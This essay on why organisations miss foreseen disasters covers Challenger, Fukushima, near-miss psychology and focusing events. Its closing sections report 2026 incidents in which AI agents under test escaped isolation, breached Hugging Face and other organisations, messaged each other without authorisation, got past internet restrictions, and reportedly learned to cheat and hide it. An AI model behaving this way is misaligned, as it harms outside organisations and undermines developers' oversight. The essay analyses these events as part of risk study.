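A forecaster can imagine catastrophes well and still have good reasons to give a low estimate of extinction risk. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill even the people on remote islands, in submarines and in polar research stations, or leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. Humanity has lasted for about 200,000 years. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record to argue that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They also examined survivorship bias and judged that it was unlikely to change the result much. A forecaster who starts from such a low rate needs strong evidence before she accepts a risk of several per cent within a century.

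The tournament results partly support her view. Individual participants in both groups did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who expects little change will be right about most predicted upheavals. She can also point out that specialists who spend years on one danger learn every argument that it is real, while fewer people are paid to look for reasons it won't happen.

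These are good reasons to start with a low estimate, but weaker reasons to keep it low when the technology is new. The 200,000-year record puts an upper limit on estimates of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but not from advanced AI, which did not exist during that time. The no-change rule can be right on a hundred questions and still miss the one event that matters. It would also have missed the AI progress that the superforecasters thought so unlikely.

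Very low estimates are most convincing for colliders and atmospheric ignition, because physicists could describe the feared process, assume the worst about it and check the conclusion against independent evidence. Estimates of the risk from AI, whether low or high, rest mainly on judgement. A decision-maker therefore has no precise number, but may not need one to take the risk seriously. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the specialists' 3% implies 240 million. Either figure would justify a large effort to reduce the risk, so the choice between them matters most when a precaution is very expensive or may not work.

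## Why do organisations miss disasters that some of their members foresaw?

Often one person sees the danger and another decides what to do about it, and the warning weakens as it passes between them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had described in writing how its booster rockets could fail. Three years before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami about as high as the one that later struck could hit the plant. In both cases, others in the organisation reinterpreted the warning, kept it to themselves or postponed a response, usually for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

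### Disasters that build up for years

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official reports on 84 British accidents and disasters. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that a disaster usually has an incubation period, during which events accumulate that conflict with an organisation's beliefs about its dangers. Either nobody notices these events or those who notice can't get others to act. The period ends when a trigger, such as a storm or a spark, exposes the hidden problem.

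One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid down a hillside in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the coal authorities about the danger to the school. Turner thought such warnings fail for several reasons. The coal industry looked for danger underground, so it paid little attention to its waste heaps. Officials tend to assume that outsiders who complain don't understand the subject. A well-defined problem can also draw attention away from a vaguer and worse one. Finally, the facts may be spread among many people, none of whom knows enough to be alarmed.

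Turner started from disasters and worked backwards to their causes, which limits what his cases can prove. Organisations that never have a disaster may also ignore complaints and leave information scattered. His theory is therefore better at explaining how a warning can get lost than at predicting which organisation is in danger.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss of the shuttle to a joint in its right-hand booster. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Each joint between the cases had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

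In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint apart and loosened the rings. The designers had expected the parts to press together. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief later signed two memos by Ray, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to the memos. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once pressure rose, and classed the joint as one whose failure could kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver.

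The designers had expected that no gas would touch the rings, but gas damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so NASA kept flying. In April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until somebody resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for every later flight. Three of the senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

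Cold made the danger worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol tested this by compressing a ring and then moving the metal away from it, as would happen in a joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A real joint had to seal in less than a second. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that a failure of this kind would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

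Some of this evidence did reach NASA headquarters. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on all the damage so far and called for faster work on a repair, but they also advised that it was safe to keep flying.

### The eve of the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

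Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. The managers were comparing only the flights with seal damage, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures. They left out the undamaged flights, all of which had been at 66°F or above. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. The Presidential Commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm flights afterwards, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but NASA and Thiokol already had the data.

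Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. The managers then reversed the recommendation not to launch. Lund testified that he had always had to prove that a motor was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that it would fail. Nobody could have proved that, since all but one of the joints held the next day, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, pointed out at a hearing.

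When the call resumed, a manager asked whether anyone disagreed with launching, and nobody spoke. After the call, Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might delay the ships recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy later explained that he considered the seals a problem for his own level of management, which had resolved it. The launch director, who had not known about Thiokol's objection either, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had. That is easy to say in hindsight, but he never had the chance to decide. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

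### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report, Feynman found that people at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a shuttle at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

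The engineers' figure fitted the record of other rockets. About 1 in 25 flights with solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

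The engineers did not all agree. For a failure of the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's estimated 1 in 300, while NASA's managers again gave 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' 1 in 100 than to the managers' 1 in 100,000. The record is an imperfect test, though, because NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger.

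Feynman also explained how managers had come to treat damage as evidence of safety. Gas had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers meant the beam not to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. The crack shows that something is happening that they don't understand, so they can't assume the next crack will stop at the same depth.

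### How damage became normal

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, recounts the Challenger inquiry's view that the accident was predictable and that managers failed to prevent it, although they knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed, arguing in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She attributed the accident to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept what their own standards originally ruled out.

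Organisations can come to accept a danger in small steps. Engineers find damage the design did not allow for, investigate it, find a reason to tolerate it and formally accept the risk. When the next flight returns safely, their reasoning seems sound. The accepted damage then becomes the standard for judging the next case, so slightly worse damage looks like a small change, even though the original standard was no damage.

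Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying at temperatures within the range of earlier flights. In December 1985 another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended that NASA mark the seal problem as closed on its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. He told the inquiry that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

But not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a memo in October 1985 with the word "HELP!", and he told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. Asked whether he had raised this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The sociologist Charles Perrow criticised Vaughan for using culture to explain what he saw as a matter of power. The inquiry came closer to Perrow's view, concluding that Thiokol's managers had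 reversed their advice to please a major customer. It seems that normalisation better explains why the shuttle kept flying through 1985, and that power better explains the managers' reversal during those thirty minutes.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres. It based this figure on a tsunami that had crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960. The company raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea.

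In 2002 a Japanese government committee of earthquake experts concluded that an earthquake causing a very large tsunami could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's northeast coast. It estimated the chance over thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. There was no record of such an earthquake directly off Fukushima. When TEPCO's engineers applied the committee's assumption to their plant there in 2008, they calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

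Two official inquiries, one for the Japanese government and one for parliament, examined how the company responded to this number. In June 2008, engineers presented it to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. In July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how to estimate tsunamis. The company would keep using the existing method in the meantime. Muto and Masao Yoshida, a senior manager who later led the plant through the accident, thought the 15.7-metre figure rested on a hypothetical assumption and did not expect such a wave.

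TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the site. Water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and concluded that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it.

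The warning had reached the top of the company in a weaker form. According to evidence in later trials, Yoshida told a 2009 meeting attended by TEPCO's chairman that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres might come. This presented a calculation by the company's own engineers as the opinion of unnamed people. TEPCO may also have been distracted by what Turner called a decoy. An earthquake had shut down its largest nuclear plant in 2007, and its managers were busy protecting reactors against shaking.

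Other companies had prepared better. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had built it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely.

Japanese courts have judged TEPCO's executives less harshly than the parliamentary inquiry did. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence because it did not consider the 2002 forecast reliable enough to require them to stop the plant. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In an earlier case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. This argument is reasonable for a wall but less convincing for watertight doors or spare generators on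 higher ground, which would have cost less and would not have depended on the wave's direction.

### Plans that nobody could carry out

Having a plan for a disaster can also stop people from examining the danger. The sociologist Lee Clarke described this in *Mission Improbable* (1999). An organisation that wants to run something dangerous usually has to show regulators and the public how it would handle an accident. If nobody has handled an accident as large as the one in the plan, the planners treat it as a bigger version of something they can handle. Clarke called such a plan a "fantasy document", because it looks like a working plan but rests on abilities that nobody has. It reassures outsiders and can also convince managers that somebody else has the danger under control.

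His cases included plans for responding to large oil spills. A group of oil companies in Alaska promised to get equipment to a spill within five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the equipment took more than twice as long to arrive, and crews never recovered most of the oil.

Japan's nuclear safety guidelines similarly exempted companies from preparing for a long loss of all mains and generator power, on the assumption that engineers would restore it quickly. At Fukushima, workers had to take batteries from cars to power the instruments. An imperfect plan can still be useful if people practise it and learn where it fails, so the sign of a fantasy document is that nobody has tested it under realistic conditions.

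### Accidents that nobody saw coming

In some disasters nobody has a specific warning to pass on. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will produce major accidents however carefully people run them. Nathaniel Cooke, who summarises the theory for forecasters, explains that it depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if one part can affect many others in ways its operators can't follow. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly causes changes in others, leaving little time or slack to correct a mistake. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for, and the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

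Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made the operators think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see.

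Perrow recommended letting local staff make decisions in complex systems, because they understand the details, and centralising control in tightly coupled systems, because there is no time for discussion. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements at once, so he thought society should abandon some technologies. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each one also adds complexity.

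Cooke notes that critics find Perrow's theory vague, hard to test and too fatalistic. Other researchers point to high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control, which run complex systems with few accidents by constantly looking for small failures and deferring to whoever has the most expertise. The theory also fits Challenger poorly, because a known weakness in one part caused that accident. Better communication might have saved Challenger, but people can't warn of a combination of faults that nobody has thought of.

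### When most warnings are false

Organisations receive many more warnings than they have disasters, and a senior manager who investigated every warning would have no time for other work. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's solid rocket booster project, told the Challenger inquiry that his level handled many problems that never reached Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Once people know about an explosion, hindsight bias makes the warning that proved right look clearer than it did among the others. Managers therefore have good reason to filter warnings, but they can filter out too many.

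Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 warnings a year, of which two are real. Acting on any warning costs $10 million, and acting on a real one always prevents a disaster that would cost $3 billion. Each level of management passes on 80% of the real warnings it receives and 30% of the false ones. The top managers act on every warning that reaches them.

| Levels of filtering | Warnings that reach the top | Real ones among them | Cost of acting | Losses prevented | Net gain |
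|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 | $10.0 billion | $6.0 billion | −$4.0 billion |
| 1 | 301 | 1.60 | $3.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2 | 91 | 1.28 | $0.9 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 3 | 28 | 1.02 | $0.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 4 | 9 | 0.82 | $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

Acting on every warning would cost more than the disasters. Two levels of filtering give the best result, even though about 90 of the 91 warnings that reach the top are false. A third level makes those warnings more reliable, but it also blocks about one more real warning every four years. Missing those real warnings costs more than removing the false alarms saves.

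If each disaster cost $30 billion, it would be best to have no levels of filtering. Acting on all 1,000 warnings would bring a net gain of $50 billion, and a single level of filtering would reduce that to about $45 billion. A filter that works well for ordinary faults can therefore be much too strict for catastrophes. Managers will have trouble noticing this, because someone who dismissed every warning would be right 99.8% of the time.

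Whether an organisation acts on a warning also depends on how much acting would disrupt its plans. On the first call that afternoon, Thiokol suggested delaying Challenger's launch until noon or later, which would have caused very little disruption. A permanent rule against launching below 53°F would have caused much more, and Mulloy objected to that. The two sides might have found it easier to agree on a delay if they had postponed discussing the rule.

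A sea wall at Fukushima would have cost TEPCO tens of billions of yen, which was modest compared with the danger. The Japanese government later estimated the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen. Suppose an earthquake of the feared kind had a 6% chance of happening within thirty years, and only one in ten such earthquakes would cause an accident that expensive. The expected loss would be 0.06 × 0.1 × 20 trillion, or 120 billion yen, which is more than the cost of the wall. TEPCO did not have the 20 trillion figure in 2008 and had reason to doubt the 6%, but that uncertainty would have justified cheap protection while the civil engineers carried out their study.

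### Officials on the risks of new technology

Governments also contain people who see a danger and can't get others to act on it. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were officials in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Nathan and Hyams grouped the responses into four themes.

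Many interviewees had doubts about existing arrangements for catastrophic risks, and several thought these arrangements would improve only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser feared that the world would prepare properly for a pandemic only after one had happened, just as the United States had rethought its security after September 11.

Nathan and Hyams called the second theme realism, meaning an awareness of how politics limits what officials can do. Interviewees described rivalry between states, unstable funding and pressure to produce quick results, partly because of elections. One thought lack of time mattered more, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

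People described how they could still have influence, often by choosing the right words. A health ministry that asks for money for "preparedness" may fail to persuade a finance ministry that has no standard definition of the word. One person thought talk of global catastrophic risk frightened senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit their existing ideas better. Another, who worked to influence legislators, had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which led to substantial spending on ethics research.

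The fourth theme was governance outside government. Several interviewees placed more hope in scientists, research funders, investors and professional standards than in new official bodies. Nathan and Hyams noticed that interviewees did not bring up, unprompted, commissions to represent future generations, which academics often propose.

These accounts resemble Challenger and Fukushima in that the people interviewed could describe the danger, and the obstacles they reported were budgets, incentives, vocabulary and crowded schedules. Nathan and Hyams recorded no new obstacles at the level of individuals. But they found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and recommendations, not all of the interviewees worked directly on catastrophic risks, and the study does not claim that they represent policymakers in general. People also rarely notice their own failures of imagination, so interviews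 are a poor way to find them.

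## Do near misses make the larger danger visible?

Near misses can make the larger danger visible, but people more often find them reassuring. A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but, by luck, did not. It seems to give people a real example to remember, which an unprecedented catastrophe lacks, with little or no loss of life. In experiments, however, people who learn that a danger has passed harmlessly tend to take fewer precautions the next time. In 2026, AI systems under test broke into the computers of real organisations, and observers could read these events as a warning, a successful test or an ordinary lapse in security.

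### A manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager was short of time and had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission went smoothly, the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived only because of the sun's chance position, or the flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft was lost because the sun was in the wrong place.

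People rated the manager who avoided failure only by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both significantly higher than the one who lost the spacecraft, even though all three had made the same choices. If anything, the near miss should have lowered the manager's rating, because it showed that the flaw was real.

In further studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier option, such as whether to keep a Mars rover moving when a dust storm threatened. Those who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt less at risk but did not necessarily think failure was less likely. A manager could therefore know the correct probability of failure and still give it too little weight when making a decision.

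Specialists also tended to take fewer precautions after a near miss. For *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters how much flood insurance they would buy. According to a summary by Newswise, people in both groups would buy less if they had escaped an earlier flood by chance, and some would buy none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

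Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, in which a wrong choice has no consequences, so people may behave differently in real storms. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions.

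### "It held" and "it nearly failed"

People can interpret a near miss in two ways. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, residents may conclude that the town can cope with hurricanes, or that it was almost destroyed. Dillon and her colleagues call the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared the two using stories about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect.

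In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some people about a past near miss that did no harm, told others about one that caused obvious damage, and told a third group about neither. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves against a new hurricane. They felt more optimistic than the others, though they were no more willing to take risks in general.

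This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a small accident will alert people to the danger. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that even a vulnerable near miss makes people neither more nor less careful than if they had heard nothing.

But the participants already knew what a hurricane can do. When a danger has no precedent, people could also learn from a near miss that a danger they had not imagined exists, but these experiments did not test that.

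### When reassurance is reasonable

Someone who takes comfort from a near miss may be reasoning well. The yearly risk of a disaster depends on two numbers:

expected disasters a year = dangerous events a year × chance that each becomes a disaster

A near miss can raise the first number or lower the second. Sandman thinks this is why safety specialists and other workers draw opposite lessons from the same event.

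Suppose a storage tank sometimes overfills, and a safety officer knows from industry records that one overfill in 100 causes an explosion. If overfills rise from one a year to ten, she correctly concludes that the yearly chance of an explosion has risen from 1% to almost 10%. Now suppose a worker already knows that the tank overfills ten times a year, but doesn't know how likely an overfill is to cause an explosion. For him, each harmless overfill is evidence that the danger is small. If he starts by treating every possible chance of explosion as equally likely, his estimate for a single overfill drops from 50% to about 8% after ten harmless ones, and to about 1% after a hundred.

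He can still become too relaxed. On his own assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next ten overfills will cause an explosion is 48% after ten harmless overfills, and still 9% after a hundred.

Offshore drilling shows why the number of near misses matters. Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, cites 28 major drilling incidents in the US Gulf of Mexico in 2009, over 60% more than in 2006. If each incident was as likely to end in disaster as before, the yearly risk of disaster also grew by more than 60%. In April 2010 the Macondo well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill.

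But hindsight bias affects such figures too. Sandman notes that investigators almost always find that near misses preceded an accident, while nobody catalogues the near misses at tanks that never blew up.

After a near miss, American nuclear regulators use a model of the plant to calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well, so their assessment depends less on how the event feels. If a main pump stops and a backup with a 1% chance of failure starts correctly, they record a 1% chance of an accident rather than a success. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* recommends adapting this method to oil wells. But the method requires a good model, and nobody has a comparable model of everything an advanced AI system might do.

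### Near misses that nobody reports

An organisation can't learn from a near miss if the people who see it keep it to themselves. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Within a year, 1,551 of them had seen a near miss, such as a miscounted sponge or a mislabelled specimen, but only 478 of those had formally reported one. People may also fail to recognise a near miss when they see one. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only a third of 349 nurses correctly identified a near miss, and most of the others called it something else, such as a hazard. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses.

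Managers can change this to some extent. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) describes a study of NASA missions by the management researcher Peter Madsen and others, which found that staff recognised near misses more often when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff awareness matters because the first people to notice a pattern may work far from those who set policy. For example, undertakers can notice an unusual rise in deaths before government departments do, according to a special issue on close calls from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2010).

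### When an accident changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which draw attention to a public problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or point to greater harm in future, and that affect a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time, so the problem is hard to keep quiet.

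The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is one of his clearest cases. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act about a year and a half after the ship ran aground. Much of the law had been under discussion before the accident, but the spill made passing it urgent.

Attention lasts longer when an organised group already wants a solution. Birkland found that American earthquakes led to more sustained work on prevention than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers kept pressing for it. No comparable group pressed for hurricane prevention, so Congress concentrated on relief for the victims. Without such pressure, interest usually fades in the way the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. People become alarmed, discover how much a remedy would cost and then turn to another problem.

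New institutions can also keep people working on a danger after the public has lost interest. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but American regulators then began to move from detailed commands towards rules based on calculated risk. In the year of the accident, the nuclear industry founded a body called INPO to inspect plants and spread lessons between them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, credits such bodies with an important role in nuclear safety.

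But reform sometimes happens without an accident. The United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, mainly for political reasons and to build confidence. Japan began to do the same only after Fukushima.

A focusing event can also draw attention to the wrong danger. The Gore commission began its work after TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, when many people suspected a bomb. Its report dealt with bombs in luggage, but the commission overlooked the use of aircraft as weapons. Investigators later blamed a fuel tank for the explosion.

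Birkland has since argued that many official "lessons learned" reports are like the fantasy documents Lee Clarke described, because nobody checks whether the organisation has learned the lessons.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computers. Between July 11 and 13, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share and download AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role on July 20, according to the technical report it published in August.

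METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* also names Meta and Google, and reports that agents from the four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year.

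Companies responded by stopping some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

On September 20, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

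The American government did not require any of these pauses. On September 29, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Three days earlier, he had said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

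By early October, the incidents had led to voluntary pauses and nonbinding promises by companies. Only a few months had passed, which is too short a time to tell whether attention will last. The incidents also differ from a typical focusing event because they left no burning building or oil-covered beach to film, and a developer usually knew about its own breach before the public did.

### Warning, successful test or ordinary failure

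The breaches are alarming if they reveal abilities that could do far more harm in other circumstances. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of possible AI-assisted terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that events in recent months had been "pretty convincing" evidence of how good the latest models are at sustained cyberattacks. He expects models that anyone can download to catch up in about six months, which would give many more people access to similar abilities by around Christmas. His argument depends on what the systems can do, so it holds even if the July attack was unlikely to become a catastrophe.

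The same events can also look like a success. None of the breaches led to a mass disaster, Hugging Face disclosed the attack quickly, the companies published accounts of what went wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic suspended work even though this set them back somewhat.

But this record is better evidence of disclosure than of containment. OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach about three months after it happened. If METR is right about what the agents were trying to do, their narrow aim may also have limited the harm more than any barrier did. That would make the incident a near miss in Tinsley and Dillon's sense.

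The number of breaches is less reassuring than it looks, because many came from the same few tests and so can't count as hundreds of independent trials under the rule of three. Five independent episodes without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 45% per episode.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal offers a less dramatic explanation. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and find no clear evidence of similarly dangerous behaviour in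 commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

They accept that AI creates new risks, and worry most about people misusing it. They are also right that a test without safeguards is a poor guide to how a product with safeguards will behave. However, the comparison with test flights leaves out who was harmed. Engineers try to fly prototypes where a crash will not hurt bystanders, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An ordinary cause also does not make an accident less serious, as the failure of the rubber seals on Challenger showed. If training rewards hidden cheating, the behaviour is likely to return until developers change the training or get better at catching it.

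These accounts are partly compatible, since poor security can explain how the agents got out while the attack still shows what they were able to do afterwards. The main disagreement is over how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in normal use. Repeated trials of the same models with their safeguards on and off could resolve that better than further debate about Hugging Face.

### The Hindenburg comparison

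Some people in the industry fear that a real disaster would provoke too strong a reaction. In February 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge compared AI to airships. The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Wooldridge told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI faced a real risk of a similar moment. Futurism also cites a report in The Economist that technology leaders fear an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

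The Hindenburg fire killed fewer people than two earlier airship crashes. The crash of Britain's R101 killed 48 people in 1930, and the crash of the American airship Akron killed 73 in 1933. But cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning, and cinema audiences around the world saw it. Aeroplanes were also improving quickly, so travellers who gave up airships could still fly.

AI differs on the second point because many businesses already depend on it and have no obvious substitute. A visible disaster might therefore lead to strict rules or a ban on certain uses rather than the end of the technology. Wooldridge's comparison still illustrates that public reaction depends on what people see and what alternatives they have, as well as on how many people die.

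### Why the sequence cannot show cause

The pauses came after the breaches, but the breaches did not necessarily cause them. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in the company's own rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down even if its agents had never breached Hugging Face. It could also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's own test results.

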